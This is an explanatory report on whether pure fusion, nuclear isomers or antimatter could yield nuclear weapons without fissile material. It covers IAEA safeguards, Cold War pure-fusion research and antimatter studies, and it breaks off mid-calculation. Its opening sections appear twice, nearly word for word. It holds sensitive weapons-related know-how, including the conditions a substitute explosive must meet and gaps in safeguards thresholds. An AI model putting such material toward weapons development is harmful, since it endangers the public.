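# Could new physics make nuclear weapons possible without uranium or plutonium?

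## Why nuclear weapons depend on uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from changes in the nuclei of atoms. Conventional explosives rely on chemical reactions, which only rearrange the electrons around the nuclei and release millions of times less energy for the same weight. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and every weapon they have built contains fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting nuclei. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues call this material essential for all types of nuclear explosive, from first-generation bombs to advanced thermonuclear weapons. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is fissile in this way, and plutonium barely occurs in nature, so it has to be made in reactors. A state that wants a bomb must therefore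 produce its fissile material first. This step, which this report calls the fissile-material chokepoint, is the slowest, most expensive and most detectable part of building a bomb.

Since the 1950s, physicists have looked at possible ways around the need for uranium and plutonium. One is the pure fusion weapon, a hypothetical bomb whose fusion fuel would ignite without a fission explosion. Another is the nuclear isomer, a nucleus in a long-lived excited state that stores energy until it decays. Physicists have also considered antimatter and a few less common ideas from particle physics. None of these ideas has led to a publicly known weapon. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates the stakes with imagined "easy nukes", bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Whether physics allows anything like this depends first on what makes uranium and plutonium unusual.

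### Fission, fusion and the chain reaction

An atom's nucleus contains positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. For example, uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons, but uranium-238 has three more neutrons. Protons repel one another, but a much stronger force with a very short range holds protons and neutrons together. The balance between these forces makes middle-sized nuclei, such as iron, the most tightly bound. Energy is therefore released when a very heavy nucleus splits into two middle-sized ones, or when two very light nuclei join.

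In fission, a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, which becomes unstable and breaks into two fragments that fly apart with great force. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts (a unit of energy physicists use for single particles), while a molecule of TNT releases about ten. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei and sustain the chain reaction a bomb depends on.

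Suppose that, on average, *k* of the neutrons from each fission split another nucleus. After *n* rounds, the number of fissions per round has grown by a factor of *kⁿ*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and runs steadily if *k* is 1, as in a power reactor. If *k* is 2, a single fission grows to about 10²⁴ after eighty rounds, which take about a millionth of a second in total. That is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Keeping *k* above 1 requires enough material, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump.

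Not every isotope can sustain the chain reaction a weapon needs. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines "fissile" isotopes as those that neutrons of all energies, including slow ones, can split. Uranium-238 is "fissionable" but not fissile, because only sufficiently fast neutrons can split it. Too few of the neutrons from its own fissions stay fast enough to keep a chain reaction going, so a block of natural uranium, which is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, cannot explode however large it is.

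Fusion joins light nuclei. The easiest pair to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen, which form a helium nucleus and a neutron. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), a public meeting in June, Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy according to *E = mc²*. Ma said fusion releases three to six times as much energy as fission from the same weight of fuel, but the fuel must be hot enough, dense enough and held together for long enough.

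Fusion is difficult to start because both nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. They meet only if they collide at enormous speed, which in practice requires a temperature of many millions of degrees. A neutron has no charge, so a uranium nucleus does not repel it. Even a neutron moving at the speed of a gas molecule in a room can enter the nucleus and trigger a fission that releases 200 million electronvolts. Fission therefore needs no heat to start, and each fission releases the neutrons that cause the next.

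Hardly anything else in nuclear physics combines those two properties. Ordinary radioactive decay starts by itself, but one decay does not make nearby nuclei decay sooner. A fusion burn can sustain itself once it has started, because the new helium nuclei heat the fuel around them, but starting it takes more concentrated energy than any chemical explosive readily supplies. In existing thermonuclear weapons, a fission explosion provides that energy. Hydrogen bombs therefore depend on uranium and plutonium as much as the bombs of 1945 did, even though fusion fuel is lighter and richer in energy.

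### The material as the barrier

The best evidence that material has been the main obstacle is how the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, spent its money. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending to the end of 1945. Of $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced the uranium, and $390 million to Hanford in Washington State, which produced the plutonium. The two sites took about 84 per cent of the total, or about 90 per cent with raw materials and a reserve production line included. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent.

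Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants rather than running them, so the United States was paying for a production system and not just the handful of bombs it had by August 1945. A country that wanted only one or two weapons, and was in less of a hurry, could spend a smaller fraction on material. But the production sites cost twenty times as much as the design laboratory, so even for such a country, material would probably cost much more than design.

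The same historian's comparison with wartime Germany is to my mind better evidence than the budget, because it separates knowledge from industry.

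## Why nuclear weapons depend on uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from changes in the nuclei of atoms. Conventional explosives get theirs from chemical reactions, which only rearrange the electrons around the nuclei and release millions of times less energy for the same weight. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and every weapon they have built contains fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting nuclei. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, call such material essential for all types of nuclear explosive, from first-generation bombs to advanced thermonuclear weapons. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the right kind, and plutonium hardly exists outside reactors and stockpiles. A state that wants a bomb therefore has to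 make its material first. This step, the fissile-material chokepoint, is the slowest, most expensive and easiest to detect.

Since the 1950s, physicists have looked for ways to make nuclear weapons without uranium or plutonium. One is the pure fusion weapon, a hypothetical bomb whose fusion fuel would ignite without a fission explosion. Others would use antimatter or nuclear isomers, which are nuclei in a long-lived excited state that store energy until they decay. A few rarer ideas come from particle physics. None of these ideas has led to a publicly known weapon. The worry is that such a weapon could be easy to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* imagines a world of "easy nukes", where anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Whether physics allows anything like that depends first on what makes uranium and plutonium so unusual.

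### Fission, fusion and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons, but uranium-238 has three more neutrons. The protons in a nucleus repel one another, while a much stronger force of very short range holds protons and neutrons together. The balance between these forces makes middle-sized nuclei, such as iron, the most tightly bound. Splitting a very heavy nucleus into two middle-sized ones therefore releases energy, and so does joining two very light nuclei.

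In fission, a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, which becomes unstable and breaks into two fragments that fly apart. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about ten from a molecule of TNT. An electronvolt is a unit of energy that physicists use for single particles. Fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei.

Suppose that, on average, *k* of the neutrons from each fission split another nucleus. After *n* rounds, the number of fissions per round has grown by a factor of *kⁿ*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and runs steadily, as in a power reactor, if *k* is 1. If *k* is 2, a single fission grows to about 10²⁴ fissions per round after eighty rounds, which take about a millionth of a second. That is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Keeping *k* above 1 requires enough material, because too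 many neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump.

Only some isotopes can be used to make a nuclear weapon. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses "fissile" only for isotopes that neutrons of all energies can split, including slow ones. Uranium-238 is "fissionable" but not fissile, because only sufficiently fast neutrons can split it. Too few of the neutrons from its own fissions stay fast enough to sustain a chain reaction, so a block of natural uranium, which is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, cannot explode however large it is.

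Fusion is the joining of light nuclei. The easiest pair to join is deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen, which form a helium nucleus and a spare neutron. At a June 2026 public meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that the helium weighs slightly less than the original ingredients, and the missing mass becomes energy according to *E = mc²*. She said fusion releases about three to six times the energy of fission. For fusion to happen, the fuel has to be hot and dense enough and stay together long enough.

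Fusion is very hard to start because both nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. They fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires a temperature of many millions of degrees. A neutron has no charge, so a uranium nucleus doesn't repel it. Even a neutron moving at the speed of a gas molecule at room temperature can trigger a fission that releases 200 million electronvolts. Fission therefore needs no heating to start, and each fission releases neutrons that can cause more.

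Hardly any other nuclear process combines those two properties. Radioactive decay starts by itself, but one decay generally does not speed up the decay of nearby nuclei. A fusion burn can sustain itself once started, because the new helium nuclei heat the surrounding fuel, but something has to ignite it. In existing thermonuclear weapons, a fission explosion does this, so hydrogen bombs depend on fissile material as much as the bombs of 1945 did, even though their fusion fuel releases more energy per kilogram.

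### Material more than knowledge

Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, shows that the main difficulty was producing the uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the money of the day. Of this, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced the uranium, and $390 million to Hanford in Washington State, which produced the plutonium. Together the two sites took about 84 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent.

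Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, points out that nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants and other one-off costs, so the United States was paying for a production system and not just the four bombs it had by August 1945. A country that wanted only one or two weapons, and was in less of a hurry, might well spend a smaller share on its material. But the production sites cost about twenty times as much as the design laboratory, so the material would probably still cost more than the design.

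Wellerstein's comparison with wartime Germany is perhaps better evidence than the budget, because it separates the role of knowledge from that of industry. German physicists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not far off. Germany never came close to a programme of industrial production, however. Physicists in many countries knew about chain reactions and critical mass before Hiroshima, so the American government could publish much of the physics soon afterwards. It kept the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants secret. Knowledge did matter, but the scarce kind was practical knowledge of how to make the material, and even that was of little use without the factories.

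Fissile material is no longer scarce worldwide. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) puts the global stock at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Much of this is in weapons or available for them. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a barrier to newcomers only as long as the existing owners keep control of their stocks.

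### How inspectors count it

The international system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons relies largely on accounting for these materials. *Viewpoint*, an introduction to safeguards by IAEA evaluator Madden, defines them as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons, and reports that they apply in 192 states. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

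The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". Its glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because that material would need further work before it could be used in a weapon.

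How often inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into bomb components after diverting it. The glossary's estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. The agency's inspection criteria start from the premise that no one can rule out such preparations in any state, so inspections focus on the nuclear material.

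Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can require less material than a significant quantity, although the term is easily misread as the minimum. The US Department of Energy, Moore notes, works with 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it cannot easily afford, so the threshold has become a political matter among member states as well as a technical one. Moore sees an arguable gap in the system because someone could in principle divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

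Counting declared material is also easier than proving that a state has no undeclared material. The agency gives its strongest assurance, the "broader conclusion", only where it finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the agency's board in June 2026 that 75 states had that assurance and 63 others were still under evaluation.

The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, and puts it at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This fits the warning by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that it could be enough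 for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month, and had reminded Iran as early as July 2025 that a check was overdue. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but the governments were concerned about the material those plants had already made.

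The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose yearbook is the standard public count of nuclear warheads, estimates even the arsenals of established nuclear powers partly from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium observers believe each state has produced. It also uses what observers can see of each state's forces.

A bomb that needed neither material would avoid all of these controls. The agency's legal definitions cover uranium, plutonium, thorium and any other source or fissionable material its board may add, so they fit hydrogen or hafnium poorly. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) pointed out that an isomer weapon would not turn one kind of nucleus into another, and so would fall outside the existing non-proliferation treaties. A working substitute would remove both the expense of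 obtaining uranium or plutonium and the alarm that doing so can raise.

### What a substitute would have to do

Fission works as an explosive because it meets several conditions together, and anything that replaced it would have to meet them too:

1. It must store enough energy.
2. Its trigger must cost less energy than it releases.
3. The reaction must spread through the material before the material flies apart.
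4. Someone must be able to obtain it in quantity.

Uranium-235 easily meets the first three conditions, and the only difficulty is producing enough of it. TNT is cheap, easy to set off and fast to react, but it releases too little energy. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set similar conditions in the early 2000s, when it paid for work on a hafnium isomer. A Texas group claimed to have triggered the isomer, but other physicists disputed this. The budget request, reprinted in AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*, set the programme three tasks: to get back more than 50 times the energy of the trigger, to find an affordable way of producing the isomer, and to develop an approach to a chain reaction.

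Stored energy is the simplest condition to check. If one event releases *E* million electronvolts from particles with a total mass of *A* units (a proton or neutron weighs about one unit), a gram of the substance holds roughly 96.5 × *E* / *A* gigajoules. A gigajoule is about the energy released by a quarter of a tonne of TNT.

| Source of energy | Released per event (electronvolts) | Mass involved (units) | Energy per gram | Multiple of TNT |
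|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | about 10 | 227 | 4.2 kilojoules | 1 |
| Hafnium isomer (hafnium-178m2) | 2.45 million | 178 | 1.3 gigajoules | about 300,000 |
| Fission of uranium-235 | about 200 million | 235 | about 82 gigajoules | about 20 million |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 17.6 million | 5 | about 340 gigajoules | about 80 million |
| Annihilation of protons and antiprotons | about 1,880 million | 2 | about 90,000 gigajoules | about 21 billion |

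The last row of the table is for antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons. When an antiproton meets a proton, the two annihilate and release their whole mass as energy. The figure is per gram of the two together. All the figures in the table assume that every particle reacts, which never happens in practice. People have also used such numbers loosely. DARPA's request, for example, put the hafnium isomer's energy at 10,000 times that of TNT, which is about thirty times too low. The isomer holds only about a sixtieth as much energy as fission, the least of any nuclear candidate in the table, but none of these candidates is ruled out for having too little energy.

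Supplying the energy for the trigger is a harder condition to meet. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus brings almost no energy with it, and after the first few neutrons the reaction supplies its own. In a substance without a chain reaction, every event needs energy from outside. For the hafnium isomer, Physics Today reports, the physicist William Herrmannsfeldt calculated from the claimants' own assumptions that it would take an average of 16 million electronvolts of X-rays to recover 2.45 million. With a chain reaction, the outside trigger would only have to start the process. Most proposals for a new explosive therefore depend on whether one event releases energy in a form that can trigger the next.

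The reaction must be fast because the energy it releases blows the material apart, and it stops once the pieces are too far from one another. In a reaction that doubles each round, more than 99 per cent of the energy comes out in the last seven rounds, and stopping three rounds early cuts the yield to an eighth. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, argued that even if someone found a chain reaction in an isomer, the assembly would break up too soon and the explosion was "guaranteed to fizzle". Fusion fuel must also react before it flies apart, and it must stay very hot and dense while it does so.

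Quantity is easy to forget because it has little to do with elegant physics. An effect can be real in a sample of a few thousand atoms and still be useless for a weapon, because a gram of anything contains at least a billion billion times as many atoms. Antimatter has by far the highest figure in the table, and nobody disputes that it annihilates, so the argument is almost entirely about how much anyone could make and store.

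Some proposals that fail these tests are ruled out more firmly than others. A proposal is ruled out by measurement if experiments or well-tested theory show that the effect is absent or far too weak. Reviving it would require showing that the experiments or the theory were wrong. A proposal is ruled out by quantity if the effect is real but the amount needed exceeds any foreseeable production by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Better technology can narrow that gap, but ordinary improvements will not overcome a factor of a billion.

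The remaining verdict, "not ruled out", applies when no known law of physics forbids an idea but no workable route to it is publicly known. This is a weaker claim than it may sound, since many things that break no law of physics will never be built. The qualifier "publicly" is needed because governments have studied some of these ideas in secret for decades, and outsiders can judge only from the energy budgets, experiments and official documents that governments and others have released.

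## The first search for a bomb without fission, from the 1950s to the 1960s

The pure fusion weapon has the clearest official verdict of the ideas that governments have studied in secret, though it is a very short one. American weapon scientists looked for such a bomb, and the US government has since admitted that they found nothing usable. Around 1960, a well-known physicist and several politicians said publicly that bombs without fission were coming, and used this as an argument against stopping nuclear tests.

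### Why weapon scientists wanted one

The main attraction of a pure fusion bomb was less fallout. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus are radioactive, and a large fission explosion spreads them over a wide area. A pure fusion bomb would produce no such fragments, although its neutrons could make nearby material radioactive.

Hydrogen bombs did not have this advantage in practice. Time explained in the 1950s that the big American bomb of 1954 used fusion but got most of its energy from splitting uranium, which produced an enormous quantity of radioactive fragments. Newer "clean" hydrogen bombs also relied on fission, although the magazine speculated that they might not. In November 1961, the American military still only hoped to come closer to a completely clean bomb, according to Time's *The Atom* (1961).

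A bomb without fission would also need no uranium or plutonium. Its fuel could still be scarce, since tritium costs around $30,000 a gram or more, according to Arjun Makhijani, a long-standing critic of research that could lead to such weapons. Doing without fissile material was important in 1949, when the first Soviet nuclear test led American officials to consider searching for more uranium and building more bombs. The need was much less pressing by 1963, when the government allowed officials to say publicly that the United States had tens of thousands of warheads. From then on, a substitute for uranium and plutonium would have been more useful to a country that had neither than to the United States, which had the best-equipped weapon laboratories.

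### What the US government has admitted

In 1998, the US Department of Energy, which runs the weapon laboratories, declassified a short statement on pure fusion weapons. According to the statement, the department had made a substantial investment in the past to develop such a weapon, no credible design had resulted, and the United States neither had one nor was developing one. The statement appears in the department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002).

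Each entry in the catalogue makes a fact public, but the documents that contain it can stay secret. According to the foreword, some entries may look terse or incomplete because the compilers copied them as exactly as they could from their sources. Most of those sources remain classified. The entry on pure fusion, for example, omits how much the department spent, in which years, and what the scientists tried, and it does not define "credible".

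The statement is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It covers only American work as of 1998 and, most importantly, does not say that a pure fusion weapon is impossible. It also does not specify whether "the department" includes the Department of Energy's predecessors. The department has existed only since 1977, and the Atomic Energy Commission ran the laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s. The natural reading is that it does include them, because the catalogue draws on the records of all three agencies that have had the job.

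The government kept this work secret much longer than its research on fusion for electricity. By 1955 it had disclosed only that it was interested in fusion reactors and where the work was going on. By 1959 it had declassified everything about that programme. It did not admit until 1998 that it had put substantial money into a fusion bomb without fission.

### Freeman Dyson's case against a test ban

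The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958, under a one-year moratorium that President Eisenhower had offered if the Soviet Union would start talks on inspection. The talks and the moratorium both dragged on. Time's *The Atom* described it as a frustrating period for the weapon laboratories.

Freeman Dyson, a British-born physicist, had his own reason to want testing to continue: he was working on Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. In a later interview, Dyson said his opposition to a test ban in those years was "inevitable", because Orion could not fly without tests. He also came to think fallout would be the project's greatest obstacle. A bomb without fission would have removed most of that obstacle, so he had a stake in the forecast he was about to make.

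In *The future development of nuclear weapons*, published in Foreign Affairs in April 1960, Dyson argued that fission-free bombs were technically possible and would come whether or not the United States chose to develop them. He warned that a country that gave up such work without being certain its rivals had done the same might find itself like the Polish army of 1939, sending horses against tanks. He compared the choice with those facing the builders of the fission bomb in 1943 and the hydrogen bomb in 1951. Once scientists discover that a terrible weapon can be made, he argued, they either make it or leave it to chance who does. He thought American possession of fission-free bombs would help keep the world stable until an international authority was strong enough to take charge of all such weapons.

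For this to count against a test ban, three things had to be true:

- fission-free bombs had to be within reach;
- the Soviet Union had to be able to develop them under a ban without anyone noticing;
- the advantage had to be large enough to outweigh what a ban would achieve.

People with inside experience supported Dyson's article. Later in 1960 Thomas Murray, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of a "third-generation weapon" that would differ from the hydrogen bomb as much as the hydrogen bomb differed from the Hiroshima bomb. Time's *The Atom* quoted him as saying that the moratorium had stopped American progress cold. Murray assumed that the Soviet Union was pressing ahead, but he offered no evidence for this in the remarks the magazine printed.

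Scientists already disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could cheat on the ban. Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, said there was no sure way to detect small or underground tests. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, led a presidential study that found detection technically feasible. Dyson at first opposed the ban, and recalled arguing about it with Bethe, then with Teller after changing his mind.

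### How Dyson changed his mind

Dyson spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's new disarmament agency, where he had to decide whether he supported a nuclear test ban. In Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalls graphing the number of tests in each year since 1945 and finding that it doubled about every three years. He thought this was because each test took about three years to prepare and raised two new questions, each of which needed another test to answer. He concluded that only a ban would stop testing from growing without limit.

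He told Retro Report that he was "converted in one moment", like St Paul. He then testified in the Senate for the test-ban treaty of 1963, knowing that it would end Orion.

This reversal on policy did not depend on whether fission-free bombs were possible. Someone could accept all the physics in the 1960 article and still conclude from Dyson's graph that testing had to stop. But the bombs Dyson had expected had not arrived either, and in his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) he conceded that the article had been wrong technically as well as morally.

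The forecast deserves attention because Dyson was an excellent physicist and knew people in the weapon laboratories. He seems to have mistakenly assumed that success was near because there was no known obstacle. No known law of physics required a fission explosion to start fusion in 1960, and none does now, but that was not enough to predict when, or whether, anyone would manage without one.

### The quarrel over the neutron bomb

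People arguing about the neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation and do less damage by blast and heat, also confused "possible" with "nearly ready". In 1961 the term usually meant a pure fusion bomb. Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told the Senate he doubted any reputable nuclear physicist would question its feasibility, but said it could be built only if the United States was free to test again.

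Officials with access to the secrets did not back Dodd. In July 1961 Time's *Science* pages reported that scientists and senior officials had strong arguments for new tests, but that the neutron bomb was not one of them because it was not advanced enough to need a test explosion. I find this the most telling reply of the period, because Dodd and Murray blamed the moratorium for holding the weapon back, and a ban on test explosions could not delay a device that was not ready to be tested.

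The moratorium collapsed soon afterwards, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off about 31 explosions in two months. If Murray was right about a Soviet lead, these tests were a good chance to see signs of it. Some American military and scientific leaders feared important breakthroughs, though Time reported in November that there was no evidence of a major advance. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Soviet Union had more ordinary reasons to test, such as making its warheads lighter and checking weapons it already had. Analysis of the debris was still going on, so this was an early judgement.

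The politicians were not discouraged. Dodd called for a crash programme of tests to develop the neutron bomb, and Senator Richard Russell of Georgia wanted some atmospheric tests to continue until the country had perfected it. Scientists still thought the bomb was several years away.

Dodd was right in one sense, because the United States did eventually build neutron bombs. In 1963 the government declassified only the fact that it was interested in "enhanced radiation" weapons, as it officially called them, and in 1978 it confirmed that the W79 warhead was one. But these weapons still used fission to start the fusion. The laboratories had achieved much of the desired military effect, but not the fission-free ignition that had made the neutron bomb sound revolutionary.

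The government also developed devices that produced less fallout but still needed fission. In 1976 it declassified the fact that it had developed these "minimum residual radiation" devices. Each partial success like this left less reason to keep looking for a pure fusion bomb.

### What a long failure can prove

Later events also count against the complaint that a lack of testing was the obstacle. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the United States went on testing until 1992. Dodd's condition was therefore met for nearly three decades, at least for underground tests, yet in 1998 the United States said that its investment in a fission-free bomb had led to no credible design.

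How much should this lower anyone's estimate that such a bomb could exist? Failure to find something counts against it only to the extent that the search would have found it. It helps to separate three possibilities:

1. **A route existed with the tools of the time.** The laboratories could have found it but did not.
2. **A route exists, but it needs later tools.** The laboratories could not have found a working version, however hard they tried.
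3. **No practical route exists.** The laboratories were bound to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three cases starts with a probability of one third, and that the laboratories had a 90 per cent chance of success if a route existed with the tools of the time. After the failure, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, lowers the probability that such a route existed from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. The other two cases rise to about 48 per cent each, and remain equally likely because failure was certain in both. The failed search is therefore strong evidence against an easy route that people overlooked in 1960, but by itself it is no evidence about whether later tools would help.

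The 90 per cent may be too high. The department called its investment substantial, but nobody outside can tell whether it paid for a determined effort or a series of small studies over many years. The laboratories also had a working fission trigger and plenty of material for it, so they could give up on an idea that a country without uranium or plutonium might have pursued much further. If the chance of success was 50 per cent instead of 90, the probability of an overlooked route falls only to 20 per cent.

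The government's statement is probably true, although a state that had found a way to make bombs without fissile material would have every reason to hide it, and outsiders cannot check the classified files. A lie would have had to last for decades, during which the United States kept building and maintaining weapons that need uranium and plutonium. Opponents of the research did not claim that anyone had succeeded either. In the late 1990s, when the IEER's *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998) warned that fusion experiments might breach a new test-ban treaty, Peace Magazine's *Pure Fusion Weapons?* acknowledged that scientific feasibility "has yet to be proven".

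The tools have changed since then. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, without a fission explosion (Lashanlo, 2026). Makhijani thinks the facility could help revive "the old dream" of pure fusion weapons, but points out that it is the size of three football fields, far too large to be a weapon itself. Fusion without a fission trigger is therefore possible in a laboratory, and the public evidence, including the failures of the Cold War, does not rule it out in a weapon.

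## Antimatter, from early weapons studies to 92 antiprotons on a truck

A proton and an antiproton annihilate on contact at any temperature, and so do an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, which has the same mass but the opposite charge. An antimatter explosive would therefore need neither a fission bomb nor a giant laser to ignite it.

Antimatter also holds more energy per gram than anything else known, over 250 times as much as fusion fuel. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had to explain this to the public after Dan Brown's novel about a plot to destroy the Vatican with stolen antimatter. CERN's *Angels and Demons* calculates that a gram of antimatter meeting a gram of ordinary matter would release as much energy as 43,000 tonnes of TNT. Half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima bomb, which CERN puts at 20,000 tonnes.

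But antimatter can't be mined. It occurs naturally only as single particles, produced by radioactive decays and by cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere, and these soon annihilate. Anyone who wanted half a gram would have to make it particle by particle.

### Interest from rocket engineers and the military

Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 implied that antimatter should exist, and Carl Anderson discovered the positron in 1932. In 1953 the rocket engineer Eugen Sänger suggested that annihilating positrons with electrons could propel a starship. A spacecraft has to carry its own fuel, so a rocket engineer would naturally want the fuel with the most energy per gram. Physicists in California first made antiprotons in 1955.

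In 1983 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the American armed forces, studied annihilation energy for the Air Force, according to *Strategic Implications of Emerging Weapon Technologies* (Uddin, 2025). RAND then published a briefing by Bruno Augenstein, *Concepts, Problems, and Opportunities for Use of Annihilation Energy* (1985). Augenstein expected a number of applications if the problems of producing and storing antimatter could be solved satisfactorily. He proposed a short research programme to find out whether they could, before anyone decided whether to expand production.

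Much of what is public from this period concerns propulsion. A University of Dayton study for the Air Force's rocket laboratory, *Antiproton-annihilation propulsion*, looked at heating tonnes of fluid with milligrams of antimatter and concluded that this was "feasible, but expensive". It argued that every fuel is expensive in space because a rocket has to lift it there, so a very light fuel could be worth a very high price. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, also included several antimatter projects. According to Fraser, in *Antimatter Propulsion*, these projects considered antimatter as rocket fuel or as a way to drive weapons platforms in space.

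By the end of the 1990s the more hopeful engineers had mostly moved on to antimatter catalysis, which uses a small amount of antimatter to start fusion in ordinary fuel that then supplies most of the energy. (Muon catalysis is a different idea that uses a heavy relative of the electron.) *Antimatter Production for Near-Term Propulsion Applications* (Schmidt, Gerrish and colleagues, 1999) compared six kinds of spacecraft engine and found it impractical to use antimatter as the only source of energy. Two designs that used antiprotons to release energy from combined fission and fusion needed no more antimatter than the paper projected could be produced in the near future, at a cost of up to $60 million a mission.

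One of the co-authors, Gerald Smith of Pennsylvania State University, later ran a small company working on positrons. By 2004 the Air Force had given him and his colleagues $3.7 million. That October, *Air Force pursuing antimatter weapons* (Davidson, 2004) in the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the Air Force was quietly spending millions of dollars on ways to use antimatter in future weapons, and that officials had promoted the programme in public until a gag order stopped them from talking about it. DefenceTalk's *USAF wants AntiMatter Weapons* repeats a claim by Kenneth Edwards, director of a "revolutionary munitions" team at Eglin Air Force Base, that positron annihilation yields 10 billion times the energy of high explosive, which is correct per gram and which nobody disputed.

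Part of the attraction was the old hope of a bomb without fallout. Positrons and electrons annihilate into gamma rays and leave no radioactive fragments. A 2010 Defense Intelligence Agency paper on positron propulsion even claimed that positrons present no radiation problem, which is hard to reconcile with the gamma rays. The historian George Dyson, Freeman Dyson's son, told the Chronicle that clean nuclear weapons are more dangerous than dirty ones because people are more likely to use them. He also thought antimatter weapons were a very long way off.

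A little interest in antimatter weapons remains. Uddin recommends that the United States invest in them, but the same article also recommends investing in antigravity, so it is weak evidence that anyone in government takes antimatter weapons seriously.

### How much antimatter a bomb would take

A proton and an antiproton each have a mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. By *E = mc²*, one annihilation therefore releases

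2 × (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules.

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules. Dividing that by the energy released when one antiproton annihilates gives 1.4 × 10¹⁶ antiprotons, or 14 million billion, which together would weigh about 23 billionths of a gram.

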